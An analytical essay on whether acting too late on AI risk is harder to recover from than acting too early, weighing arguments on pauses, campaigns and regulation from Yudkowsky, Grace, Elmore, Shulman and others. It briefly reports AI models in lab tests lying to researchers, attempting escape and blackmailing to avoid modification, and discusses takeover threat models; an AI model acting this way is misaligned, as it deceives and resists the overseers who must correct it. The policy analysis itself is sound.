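# Is acting too late on AI risk really harder to recover from than acting too early?

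## What the premise claims and what "recoverable" means

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes engineers who test models for dangerous abilities and campaigners who want governments to slow the technology down. All of them plan around the unknown date when AI becomes capable enough to do catastrophic damage. Many use the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the marker, usually meaning a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Estimates of when it will arrive change considerably. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, note that in one large expert survey the median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the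 year before. Other estimates have moved later. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030.

A pivot is a large shift of people, money or political effort from one AI safety strategy to another, based on beliefs about when dangerous AI will arrive. A pivot is early if it comes well before the time when it would have done the most good, and late if it comes after that time. People who favour pivoting soon often rely on the asymmetry premise, which holds that being late risks an irreversible catastrophe while being early only wastes resources.

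The premise is intuitively appealing. Suppose a foundation pays twenty researchers to work on a careful programme that needs ten years, and it sees one chance in ten that dangerous AI arrives within three. If it moves them to quick, practical safeguards and AI takes fifteen years, it loses perhaps two years of their better work and can then move them back. If it leaves them where they are and AI arrives in three years, the programme is only about a third finished when it is needed, and there is no chance to start again. Moving them therefore looks sensible, even though it would turn out to be a mistake nine times in ten.

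The campaign group PauseAI applies this reasoning to the whole AI industry. In *mitigating pause failures*, it gives missed benefits as the downside of pausing AI development too early, and it borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's rule that, when a deadline is uncertain, one should take the action that would be best under the shortest one. The rule suits a student who does not know whether an essay is due on Monday or Friday, because the student loses only a weekend by finishing by Monday. It suits AI strategy only if acting early has a similarly small downside, which is the point in dispute.

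Policymakers are likely to meet the premise in the form given by Sarma and colleagues, in a paper that language models drafted under the direction of human researchers. They argue that if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, dangerous capabilities will go into use without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, the government will have built up testing facilities, technical talent and monitoring capacity too soon but can still use them all. This argument depends heavily on the choice of example, since testing facilities keep their value. Other early measures might not, and they also mention badly designed rules whose compliance costs favour large incumbents over start-ups.

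### Four kinds of pivot

"Resources" is a loose word, and what an early pivot costs depends on what its authors shift.

The premise best fits the case of moving researchers. They lose time and some of their expertise, but someone who leaves mathematical theory for model testing can go back, a little out of practice, and will have learned something in the meantime.

Spending a fund is harder to judge, because the money does not come back but what it bought may last. Sarma and colleagues single out purchases they expect to be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or by a quite different technical route: expertise inside government, the capacity to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking capability trends, and forums for international coordination. Buying these too early loses much less than paying for a safety technique tied to an AI design that developers later abandon.

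Campaigning for a law draws on lawmakers' attention, allies' patience and the public's willingness to hear the same warning again. A successful campaign can be a greater burden than a failed one, because it leaves a rule that officials must enforce and companies organise themselves around, whether or not the rule addresses the danger.

A pause is a deliberate halt or slowdown in building more capable AI. It is unilateral if one developer or country does it alone, and coordinated if its main rivals do it too. In a coordinated pause, the main rivals keep their relative positions if they all comply. A company that halts its training of new models alone gives up some of its lead, the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival, and it may have hoped to use that time for safety work later.

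Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relies on this distinction in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models grow more capable. The company argues that if one developer stopped to put protections in place while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research institute GovAI, identifies this as the company's main justification for rewriting the policy in February 2026. It also reports a second justification, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher capability threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. An early promise to pause can therefore undermine the evidence on which a later pause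 would depend. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in concluding that it should keep going, and it concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". But the argument does not depend on the company's motives, and it applies to any developer whose rivals would not stop.

### Size, likelihood and permanence

The premise conflates three things that can vary separately: how large a loss is, how likely it is, and whether anyone can undo it.

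Some very large losses are recoverable. A few AI models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and other sectors, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that a fault in one can spread to every application that depends on it. Such a fault could do enormous damage within a week, and repairs would be disruptive. But the developer could fix the model, customers could switch to another, and society would then have the options it had before.

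Some small losses, however, are permanent. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and as Bengio and colleagues note, nobody can recall it after release. If a developer publishes a modest one and finds a month later that it is slightly too good at writing scam emails, the harm is minor but permanent.

The asymmetry premise gets its force from a loss at the extreme of both scales. After an existential catastrophe, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), humanity cannot learn from the mistake and put better safeguards in place. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar point conditionally: if superintelligent AI does pose existential risks, humanity likely gets only one chance to respond correctly. A loss can be permanent without being probable, so an argument that goes straight from "we could never undo it"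 to "we must act now" leaves out how probable the loss is. Sarma and colleagues warn that, taken to extremes, the asymmetry can justify almost any level of precautionary spending, because anyone can defend the next safety investment by pointing to a remote catastrophe.

The other half of the premise, that an early move "only wastes resources", has the same fault. This means both that the loss is small and that people can recover it, but a small loss could still be permanent. For example, a campaign group might spend very little money but lose the one committee chair who was prepared to listen.

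In the sense that matters for strategy, a mistake is recoverable if people can still regain in time the options that matter. A recoverable mistake can therefore cause irreversible harm. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, observes that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, many of which a well-behaved superintelligence might remove. On his account, a needless delay leads to deaths that nobody can reverse, a harm of acting too early that PauseAI's phrase "miss out on the benefits" understates. (Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive; he grants that if future generations count too, even very long delays can in theory be worth it when they reduce existential risk.) Yet a year of such deaths leaves governments and developers about as able to deal with dangerous AI as they were before, so the deaths affect the size of the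 loss rather than whether the mistake is recoverable.

### Both mistakes against the same moment

A fair comparison measures "in time" against the same point for both mistakes, the later moment when action matters most. People disagree about when that is. For many settings of his model, Bostrom finds it best to move quickly to AGI capability and then pause briefly before full deployment, which puts the moment late in development. Others would put it sooner, before any developer has a system that dangerous. A late pivot is unrecoverable if the moment has already passed. An early pivot is unrecoverable if, when the moment comes, the people who made it lack something they need and would otherwise have had, such as money, allies or a lead.

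A coalition might campaign for a pause in 2027 because of a forecast that proves five years too early, and lose the vote. If lawmakers are willing to listen again in 2032, the coalition has wasted a campaign. If they remember only the false alarm and refuse to listen, the 2027 defeat was as final as acting too late. Nobody could have known in 2027 which would happen. This makes the premise hard to test, because the damage from acting too early may stay hidden until it matters.

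Early mistakes leave time to fix them. A foundation that has spent all its money can look for new donors, and a discredited campaigner can hand over to someone else. But that time only helps if the repair is quick enough. If the foundation takes ten years to replace its money, the new funds will be too late for work that has to be done in six.

Lateness also has degrees. Someone who pivots two years after the ideal date may still be in time, though the last safe date to start is some time before the change must be complete. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about their forecasts, argues in *ai pause the case for asap* that nobody can "pause on a dime". Stopping will take a while, and models will keep improving in the meantime. She also suggests that pausing early can make a society better able to pause later, since it will already have built the means to do it.

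Bostrom's discussion of safety tests shows why the ability to act matters so much. When nobody knows how risky a system is, he argues, the best plan is to launch soon if the tests go well and wait if they show signs of danger. But the tests are of little use unless decision-makers are "willing and able" to let the results change what they do. An early mistake that used up that willingness would leave them with good evidence they couldn't use.

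### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) describes an "evidence dilemma" about timing: AI systems are becoming more capable quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess, so policymakers will probably have to decide before the evidence is clear. Acting too early may entrench ineffective interventions, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Governments initiated the report, a scientific assessment, at an AI summit in 2023. More than a hundred independent experts contributed, with guidance from nominees of over thirty countries and international bodies. The report makes no policy recommendations and does not necessarily represent the views of those governments.

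The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described the two dangers differently. It said early measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting might make mitigation impossible, for instance if capabilities leapt suddenly. That is very nearly the asymmetry premise. The 2026 edition is less lopsided. It says early measures may be "ineffective or even harmful", and the verb "entrench" implies that they may stay in place after they have clearly failed. So the nearest thing to an official statement of the problem already says that early errors can do more than waste resources, though it doesn't estimate how often they cause harm or claim that the two dangers are equally grave.

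Bengio and colleagues also give an example of how an early rule can become outdated. Some current rules base a developer's obligations to manage risk on the amount of computing power used to train its model. Developers have since made large gains by letting models compute for longer while they answer, which a training threshold does not count. Major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best systems improve significantly from month to month, so an outdated rule might well still be in force when a better one is needed.

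*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) contends that delaying action for lack of "enough" evidence could impair policymakers' ability to take necessary action. It quotes an account of early research on global warming and the ozone hole, in which scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it. Governments that wait for evidence may therefore not get it, because someone often has to act first to produce it. Measures that produce evidence are also among the early actions people are least likely to regret.

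### What the answer depends on

Whether either mistake is recoverable therefore depends on the facts, not on the kind of mistake. The answers to four factual questions determine how much acting too early can destroy, how much acting too late must destroy, and how likely dangerous AI has to be for acting early to be the better bet.

One question is whether asking early uses up political support. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, says he has normally thought of the problem as having "limited chips to spend on pausing", though he accepts that a pause today might make a later one more likely, as Grace believes. Another is whether early moves speed up a race between developers or hand the lead to a less careful one, which is Anthropic's worry about stopping alone. A third is whether funders who spend heavily now will have any money left when it would do the most good.

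The last factor is the pace of AI progress. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan agrees that he is assuming that, if he is wrong to rely on gradually strengthened defences, a clear warning sign would appear before it was too late. If that assumption holds, people who are late to act would often find out while they could still respond. But if capabilities jump, the catastrophe may be the first clear sign.

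## The case that only lateness is fatal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that any clear sign will come. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement, they consider the hope that a warning shot, an alarming AI incident short of catastrophe, will push governments to act in time. They allow that it might, but advise against relying on it because preparation can't wait "until a superintelligence is already trying to kill us".

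### Alarms that nobody heeds

One of their reasons is that an AI's danger may not grow in proportion to its ability. They write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as an early primate did not get a tenth of the way to the moon. Systems too weak to do much harm may never do anything clearly alarming, and a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that lets people shut it down at the last second.

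People have also been quick to discount the warning signs so far. In laboratory tests, AI models have lied to researchers, tried to escape from the servers they ran on and attempted blackmail to avoid being modified. Yudkowsky and Soares write that around 2010, people said the world would surely take notice if anyone caught an AI lying to its creators. When it happened, few people took much notice. Yudkowsky and Soares find this understandable, because the models misbehaved only some of the time, in contrived scenarios, and may have been playing a role.

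Yudkowsky and Soares call one form of this the Lemoine effect, after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA language model was sentient. *The Lemoine Effect*, another page of the supplement, argues that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI too early, and everyone else correctly dismisses it because the technology of the day does not justify it. Once the technology does justify it, nobody can easily raise the alarm again, because society has learned not to take that worry seriously. Yudkowsky and Soares think Lemoine was probably wrong about LaMDA, but they are troubled that the major developers responded by discouraging their chatbots from claiming to be conscious and did not address the underlying question.

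A real disaster might not help either. An AI disaster that people survive would almost certainly involve a fairly weak system, so they could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for instance, AI companies might say that they had to hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics.

The supplement's best evidence is the COVID pandemic. Some biosecurity experts had long warned about laboratory leaks and about gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more lethal or more contagious. Scientists still dispute whether a leak started the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a remote chance that one did should have been enough for governments to ban the riskiest experiments, which few researchers do and which have brought little benefit. In August 2025 such work was continuing largely unrestricted around the world, although the United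 States seemed inclined to stop funding it. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that a ban is now harder to get because the issue has become more political.

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some members of the US government already wanted to topple the government of Iraq, which was largely unconnected with the attacks, and they used the shock to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a warning shot helps people who have prepared for it. That is a good argument for preparing early, but the example is uncomfortable because the prepared plan went ahead whether or not it addressed the danger.

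Indifference to laboratory results is weaker evidence than COVID. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the systems involved could not have done major harm, so ignoring the results was at least defensible and is little guide to how governments would respond to an AI that had hurt people.

### One attempt

Missing the warnings would matter less if people could fail and try again. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky uses three historical failures to argue that they could not do so with artificial superintelligence (ASI).

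Nobody could repair NASA's Viking 1 lander by hand on Mars, so its engineers designed it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 controllers sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. They never regained contact, so they could not send a correction.

NASA's Mars Observer probe, launched in 1992, failed three days before it was due to enter orbit, even though its builders knew the relevant physics and had earlier probes to learn from. The best guess afterwards was that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests in a vacuum chamber on Earth would not have reproduced those conditions exactly.

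France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of border fortresses, in 1929. French generals estimated that an army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, enough time to move troops there. In 1940 German forces came through too quickly for that plan to work, and France had no chance to apply what it had learned.

Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence combines all these difficulties. A theory for surviving an AI that could kill everyone can be tested beforehand only on AIs too weak to do so. That weakness makes the tests safe, but it also makes them a poor guide to how the stronger AI would behave. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. The borrower might repay the ten dollars because only the billion is worth stealing.

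He argues that researchers can run thousands of experiments on weaker AIs and still get only one attempt at the project as a whole, just as a company can redesign a shoe many times and still have only one chance to succeed as a business before the money runs out. He does not claim that a superintelligence would win instantly, or that nobody can learn anything from earlier systems, though he complains that critics read him that way.

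Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith places the first critical try at the point, if there is one, when AIs gain roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. He accepts that failure there could be final. But he points out that researchers still learn from smaller failures, for example by catching an AI trying to take over. People also sometimes get hard things right first time. The moon landing worked because engineers had practised in less dangerous but similar enough conditions.

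A commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed that how much a lesson from a weak system carries over to a strong one is a question of degree. Yudkowsky's examples cannot settle how much, because he chose cases that failed. They show that careful people sometimes fail on the first real attempt. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable causes, and six of its seven attempts to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares use that case to argue that AI developers are in a worse position than rocket engineers. They say that when a model misbehaves, its developer cannot find the faulty part, and so retrains the model until the behaviour becomes rare. If they are right, few lessons will carry over, though more will if researchers get much better at seeing what goes on inside models.

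In his earlier essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky concedes that he is not claiming any of the difficulties he lists would be unsolvable for human scientists who had a hundred years and unlimited retries. That makes time valuable, which is an argument for starting early, but it does not settle the downsides of doing so.

Readers can also accept that there is only one attempt without sharing his pessimism. The Argument's critical review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, identifies three explicit premises in the book: a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this is doomed. Only the first premise is needed to show that a failure could be final. The other two concern how likely failure is.

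In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the legal scholars Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue, without relying on those two premises, that the precautionary principle obliges states to regulate AI under the human right to life. They acknowledge that most experts who warn of extinction do not call it probable. The principle, familiar from environmental law, holds that governments should not postpone preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty when delay may have irreversible consequences.

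Lawmaking is slow, which is also a practical reason to act soon. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio makes this argument to people who think AGI is several decades away, since their forecast may be wrong. He adds that before ChatGPT, most AI researchers, including him, thought its level of ability was decades away.

### Katja Grace's four answers

Katja Grace's post is addressed to people who accept that a pause will be necessary but still want to wait. She lists four of their reasons and responds with four claims of her own, which she says are at least as likely to be true. That modest standard limits what her argument can prove.

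Some people would wait until the last possible moment to pause, so that the most capable AI is available to help with safety research during the pause. Grace's answer is that stopping takes time, though her commenters disagreed about how much. One thought the US government could get about 80 per cent of the way by telling the big American companies to stop, and cited its controls on Anthropic's Fable model as evidence that it can move fast. Another expected it to take years to win over policymakers and the public, work out how to track chips, negotiate, and negotiate again when the first talks fail, followed by perhaps two more years before the agreement takes effect. Both could be right, since an order to a few companies is much simpler than a verified agreement between rival countries. In either case, the delay is a reason to *prepare* a pause early. A government could draft the treaty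 and build the tracking system now without stopping development yet.

Another argument for waiting is that society has a limited willingness to pause and should save it. Grace replies that a first pause would make a second easier, both by leaving machinery in place and by changing opinion. Many people now don't support a pause because they think it is impossible, and a first pause would show them that it isn't. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument in 2022 from the study of American politics, where presidents who get their bills through Congress tend to gain influence and win more votes later.

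Both arguments are about early efforts that succeed. A campaign that asks for a pause and is refused gains no practice and no reputation for winning, so the arguments apply only if "early pause" means an actual pause, not just an early request for one.

Even a successful first attempt may not help later ones. One commenter on Grace's post gave the pandemic as an example. Before 2020, most people probably agreed in the abstract that emergency measures could be necessary. Fewer agreed once governments imposed them, and the opposition has since had years to organise. Other commenters objected that a pause in AI research would hardly affect most people's daily lives, that the American programme to develop and distribute vaccines was a success to build on, and that a second AI pause would come when the danger was more obvious. The first commenter, who admitted to relying on impressions rather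 than data, thought the pandemic had probably improved scientific knowledge but worsened public attitudes. On this view, whether a first attempt helps depends on whether people come to believe that it worked, was fair and was worth doing.

That is harder to achieve if the pause comes when the danger is still low. A commenter who was "basically 50-50" on whether pausing early would make a later pause more or less likely worried mainly that China might catch up if the United States paused alone, and that powerful interests could say, probably rightly, that the pause had done little to reduce immediate risk. I think this is the best objection in the thread, because it describes how a first pause could achieve its aims and still weaken the case for a second.

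Others fear that the public will turn against AI safety work if a pause causes large losses and the danger never appears. Grace expects the opposite. She thinks people dislike AI but feel powerless because they believe technological progress can't be stopped, and that seeing institutions control it would energise them. Commenters doubted that people dislike AI that much, since AI apps have topped the download charts for years. One also argued that a regulator whose only job is to prevent accidents has no reason ever to lift a pause, and gave nuclear power as the precedent. A pause that nobody could lift would cause a large, permanent loss of AI's benefits but, like the deaths Bostrom counts, it would not leave people less able to deal with dangerous AI.

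Grace also disputes the remaining reason for waiting, that current models are not dangerous. She thinks some of them probably are, to a degree, that nobody can tell how dangerous the newest ones are, and that by the time people are confident it will be very late to start. A commenter added that to stop at the last safe moment, someone would have to know that one version of a model was safe and that the next would destroy civilisation, and nobody understands AI well enough to know that. This is Grace's most convincing answer, and it counts against any plan that depends on precise timing.

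Her modest standard limits the rest of her argument. If a first pause is about as likely to make a second one harder as to make it easier, an early pause still has downsides that may not be small, and it has to be justified by what it achieves at the time.

### Support built before it is needed

Holly Elmore, who campaigns in the United States for an indefinite global pause, goes further than Grace. She argues that nobody can time a request for a pause, so campaigners have to start asking now to get one at any date. She says that stopping just short of superintelligence would be reckless even if everyone agreed to it, because nobody knows where that line is and a single breach of the pause would cross it. Winning support, she adds, will take an unknown amount of time. She disagrees with the researcher Carl Shulman, who thinks a pause would achieve far more later, when AI is advancing fastest.

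She also responds to the problem of unheeded warnings. She expects a frightening AI incident to strengthen the case for a pause mainly among people who already know that a pause is an option and can see how it might have prevented the incident. Campaigning before the incident introduces them to the idea.

Elmore's most useful point is that waiting can do permanent damage well before any catastrophe. A pause is feasible now partly because only a few companies can train the most advanced models, and most of them depend on one supplier, Nvidia, for chips. That may change. Meanwhile, people may come to rely on AI and enjoy using it, companies may become closely involved in writing their own rules, and the industry will keep making its case to the public whether or not anyone answers. By the time the danger is clear, people may have lost both the ability and the will to stop. This is a stronger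 reason to fear acting too late than the mere possibility of extinction, because we can name what would be lost and check whether we are losing it.

She acknowledges that the main risk of campaigning early is that AI safety becomes a party-political issue. In her "nightmare scenario", Donald Trump says he wants to pause AI, and his opponents start to favour acceleration. She thinks campaigners can do little to prevent this beyond building a broad coalition, and that AI will become political whatever they do. She also rejects the worry that campaigning will alienate allies, arguing that the people most hostile to a pause never supported one. A reader of her 2023 essay was less sure, and asked whether Microsoft executives would still have signed that year's open letter on the risk of extinction if protests had begun six months earlier. Signing a statement is much weaker support than backing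 a pause, but those signatures had some value, and an earlier campaign could have lost them.

### What an early move costs

The arguments about unclear warnings and single attempts give good reasons to fear acting late, but they don't show that acting early does little harm. The precautionary principle, as Druzin and colleagues state it, has the same gap. It is a rule that governments should not delay when delay may be irreversible, and it does not cover precautions that are themselves irreversible.

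Bengio, like PauseAI, treats delayed benefits as the only downside of moving early. He suggests that it may be worth slowing down and finding "the cure for cancer a bit later" to control the risks. If delay were the only downside, few people who took extinction seriously would refuse to slow down. But an early move could also make a later one less likely to succeed, so the size of the catastrophe cannot settle when to move. If a badly timed campaign makes governments even slightly less willing to stop a dangerous system, that added risk has to be multiplied by the same enormous loss.

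Defenders of the premise themselves describe the Lemoine effect, in which alarms raised too early teach society to ignore later ones. If they are right about this, raising an alarm too early does lasting harm. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that some easily alarmed person will always speak first, so keeping quiet gains nothing, much as Elmore says that AI will become political anyway. That reply is fairly convincing for one engineer but less so for a foundation deciding whether to put most of its money behind a message, because a large campaign can change how many people hear the false alarm and whom they blame for it.

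*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, makes the only developed argument that acting early does little harm, and it covers only process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, while process regulation limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Suppose a government makes developers register any model that costs more than a certain amount to train. If the threshold is badly chosen, some companies fill in unnecessary forms, but the government still learns who is building what.

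They propose fifteen measures of this kind, including independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They answer the complaint that these are burdensome by pointing out that the leading developers have already publicly committed to some of the heaviest, such as risk assessments. Critics also complain that such rules lead to stricter ones. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that this is the purpose of evidence. They do not count the political effort of getting the rules passed, which may be considerable.

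If governments act late, some evidence of AI risks may never exist, because companies have legal reasons not to create it. Casper and colleagues quote advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a design fault could later help an opposing lawyer. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. A rule passed later can require companies to report the next incident, but it can't recover records that nobody kept.

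The paper does not extend the argument to substantive rules. For those, it accepts that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to wait, though not always a decisive one. Early regulators can easily focus on the wrong risk. According to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), authorities in the first days of steam trains worried that passengers would run out of oxygen at more than 20 miles an hour, and neglected the much greater danger of exploding boilers. But the article rejects waiting, which it compares to letting pollution run its course before starting to clean up. Leicht's *A Moving Target* is more sceptical. It calls precaution a "treacherous" basis for regulating technology and cites the European Union's AI Act as an example.

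The argument that paperwork is a small burden applies to some of the preparation for a pause, though not to the pause itself, which is about as substantive as a rule can be. One of the fifteen measures requires developers to document what procedures, if any, they have for shutting down their most advanced systems. A government with those documents would need less time to carry out a pause once it decided on one, and this is the delay that worries Grace. If the danger turned out to be decades away, the companies would have lost very little by writing them.

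## The case that an early move can be the unrecoverable one

Carl Shulman also favours cheap early preparation, but he opposes stopping early. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he explained why he had not signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, although he supported the later statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear weapons. He thinks a pause now could prevent a better one later. If he is right, the early move may be the irreversible one.

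### Saving a pause for when it counts

Shulman expects a pause to do the most good once AI systems can automate AI research. Each generation of systems would then help build the next, and progress would become far faster. The most serious dangers would appear at about the same time, including systems that could hack the servers they run on, disable their safeguards or undermine nuclear deterrence. Developers might have two months for safety work that needs two years, so a few extra months could help a great deal. A pause of the same length in 2023 would have allowed a little more research on much weaker systems.

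He also expects governments to be more ready to act by then, because they would have clear evidence of what AI can do. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such evidence will arrive in time. If they are right, a government that waits for the ideal moment might never recognise it, however valuable the extra months would be.

Besides being less useful, an early pause could do lasting damage if those who pause lose their lead. Shulman says that an early pause, especially a voluntary one, may remove the chance to pause later. If only the companies whose leaders worry about extinction stop work, the companies that worry least gain ground. Likewise, the United States and its allies lead in chip technology and production, and if they paused alone, influence would shift towards the states that carried on. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would also have stopped only the training of large models,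 so rivals could have gone on building chip factories and data centres.

Shulman thinks the best outcome might be an international agreement that controls the pace of progress while AI is automating AI research. Failing that, he would prefer a race between large blocs in which the leader is far enough ahead to work on safety for six months or a year. The worst outcome might be a very close race between companies. A country that used six months of its lead on the models of 2023 would not have those months when they mattered most. Strategically, the loss would be unrecoverable, because its rivals would have no reason to let it regain the time.

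He pressed the point in a discussion with Holly Elmore on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that he supports international agreements to cut nuclear arsenals but would oppose NATO destroying all its weapons at once and leaving itself open to extortion by Russia and China. He also urged campaigners to consider what happens if they fail. A step that makes a global agreement slightly more likely may not be worth taking if it leaves everyone much worse off when no agreement comes.

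Another commenter listed three ways one country's pause might not make the race closer. The rival might gain a commanding lead, which would give it more room for caution than anyone had before. It might feel less hurried and pause too. Or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips. Elmore relies on the last possibility. Shulman accepted all three as possible but thought the first two unlikely, and he expected a rival with less to copy to keep closing the gap anyway. Much depends on how heavily followers rely on the leader.

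Shulman's objection is much weaker against a pause that every major power joins. He says he might take a different view of a binding international agreement, and if one held, no country would fall behind by pausing. Such a pause could still use up political will. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that a moratorium infuriates people who are not worried about AI and gives little extra safety to people who are. Shulman agreed. Even if an early pause did some good, he would put it far down his list of requests to policymakers.

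Intense work on alignment is higher on that list, as is giving governments the ability to supervise AI companies and limit disastrous corner-cutting. He also wants measures against AI-assisted coups, misinformation and bioterrorism, which people with very different worries can support. He was enthusiastic about an American executive order that made developers report to the government when they trained powerful new models. The reports would let officials see what was happening and step in as evidence of danger grew, without giving up the ability to pause later. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. So an early measure can leave every option open and still be gone when people need it, though a reporting rule is much easier to bring back than a lost lead.

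Shulman's position is therefore compatible with a large early pivot of researchers and officials into safety work.

### Why only one pause?

The case for saving a pause assumes that people will not be willing to pause twice. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and a longtime contributor to AI safety (Forethought, *Could AI help solve philosophy*), has questioned that assumption. He did so on the Effective Altruism Forum, in an exchange with Tom Davidson about *Better Futures*, a Forethought essay series on improving the futures in which humanity survives, as distinct from preventing extinction (Tremlett 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week*).

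Dai asked why the philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote the series, would prefer to pause after AI reaches human level. MacAskill expects a surviving civilisation to achieve only about 5 to 10 per cent of the value it could. Dai saw this low estimate as a strong reason to pause immediately. He argued that many chances to improve the future arise early in AI development and are lost permanently if the world rushes past them. He would use the pause partly to work on "metaphilosophy", the study of how philosophical reasoning works and how to tell whether it is going well. The first human-level AIs might then be competent moral advisers and not just tell people what they want to hear.

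Davidson replied that a pause would do much more good, "plausibly by 10x", once AI was capable enough to help solve these problems. He would prefer an international pause in two years to one now. He called his views very tentative, and he thought a world on the verge of an international pause would be better than the actual one.

Dai then asked why there could be only one pause. Like Katja Grace, he thinks a first pause would leave behind machinery and a precedent for another. He adds that it could make the AI systems available during a second pause better aligned and more useful for the work that matters. He also doubts that waiting will produce AI that can help in the way Davidson has in mind. Training an AI system takes either huge amounts of data or quick, cheap feedback, and philosophy and long-term strategy offer little of either. AI might therefore greatly speed up coding and science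 but barely speed up philosophy, or even set it back by producing bad arguments that people find convincing. Davidson was more hopeful, pointing out that science has to wait for experiments while philosophy needs only thought, and that AI systems had seemed fairly good at philosophy so far.

Davidson's tenfold figure is a guess, but suppose it is right, so that a pause now is worth one unit and a pause in two years is worth ten. A pause now is still worth having if it lowers the chance of the later one by less than ten percentage points, and the case for it is stronger if it raises that chance. So the figure alone shows only that an early pause is less useful. Whether an early pause is unrecoverable depends on how it affects the chance of a second, and Davidson was undecided about that. He worried that people would see nothing concrete come of a pause today, and he thought almost nothing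 useful would have come of a pause shortly after the release of GPT-4 in 2023.

Waiting also has a practical weakness, since a lead saved for later helps only if the company is willing to use it. At the last moment, the company will have to choose between continuing, with some chance of disaster, and stopping, with the certain loss of much of its profit. That gives it a strong incentive to decide that the risk is small.

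### Half a pause

In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky (2023) did not think it was too soon to pause. He estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that misaligned AI would end up running the world, or something broadly similar, if people built sufficiently advanced AI soon and on roughly the current path. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, the world would stop improving general AI capabilities, building the chips most useful for large training runs and developing better algorithms. Karnofsky worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

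He worried that campaigning for this pause would produce a partial one. Some countries might pause while researchers moved to others. A law might ban large training runs but let chips and algorithms keep improving. It might have so many loopholes that careful people left AI development while careless ones raced ahead, or it might restrict the use of language models but not their training.

A pause could backfire if it banned only large training runs. Developers would keep gathering better chips and methods but could not yet combine them in a large model. When the ban ended, they could use all of these at once, and AI capabilities could jump suddenly. The computing power that accumulates unused during a pause is called a compute overhang. The ban might end because someone found a training method it did not cover, because officials accepted safeguards that only looked good, or because the public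 decided that the campaigners had "cried wolf". Karnofsky thought progress might then be much faster than if nobody had paused, with a more intense international race.

In that case an early pause would have been harmful, not just less useful, because it would have removed the time that safety work needed. But the harm depends on hardware and methods improving during the ban, the ban ending before safety work has caught up, and developers being ready to move ahead when it ended. Karnofsky did not estimate how likely this was.

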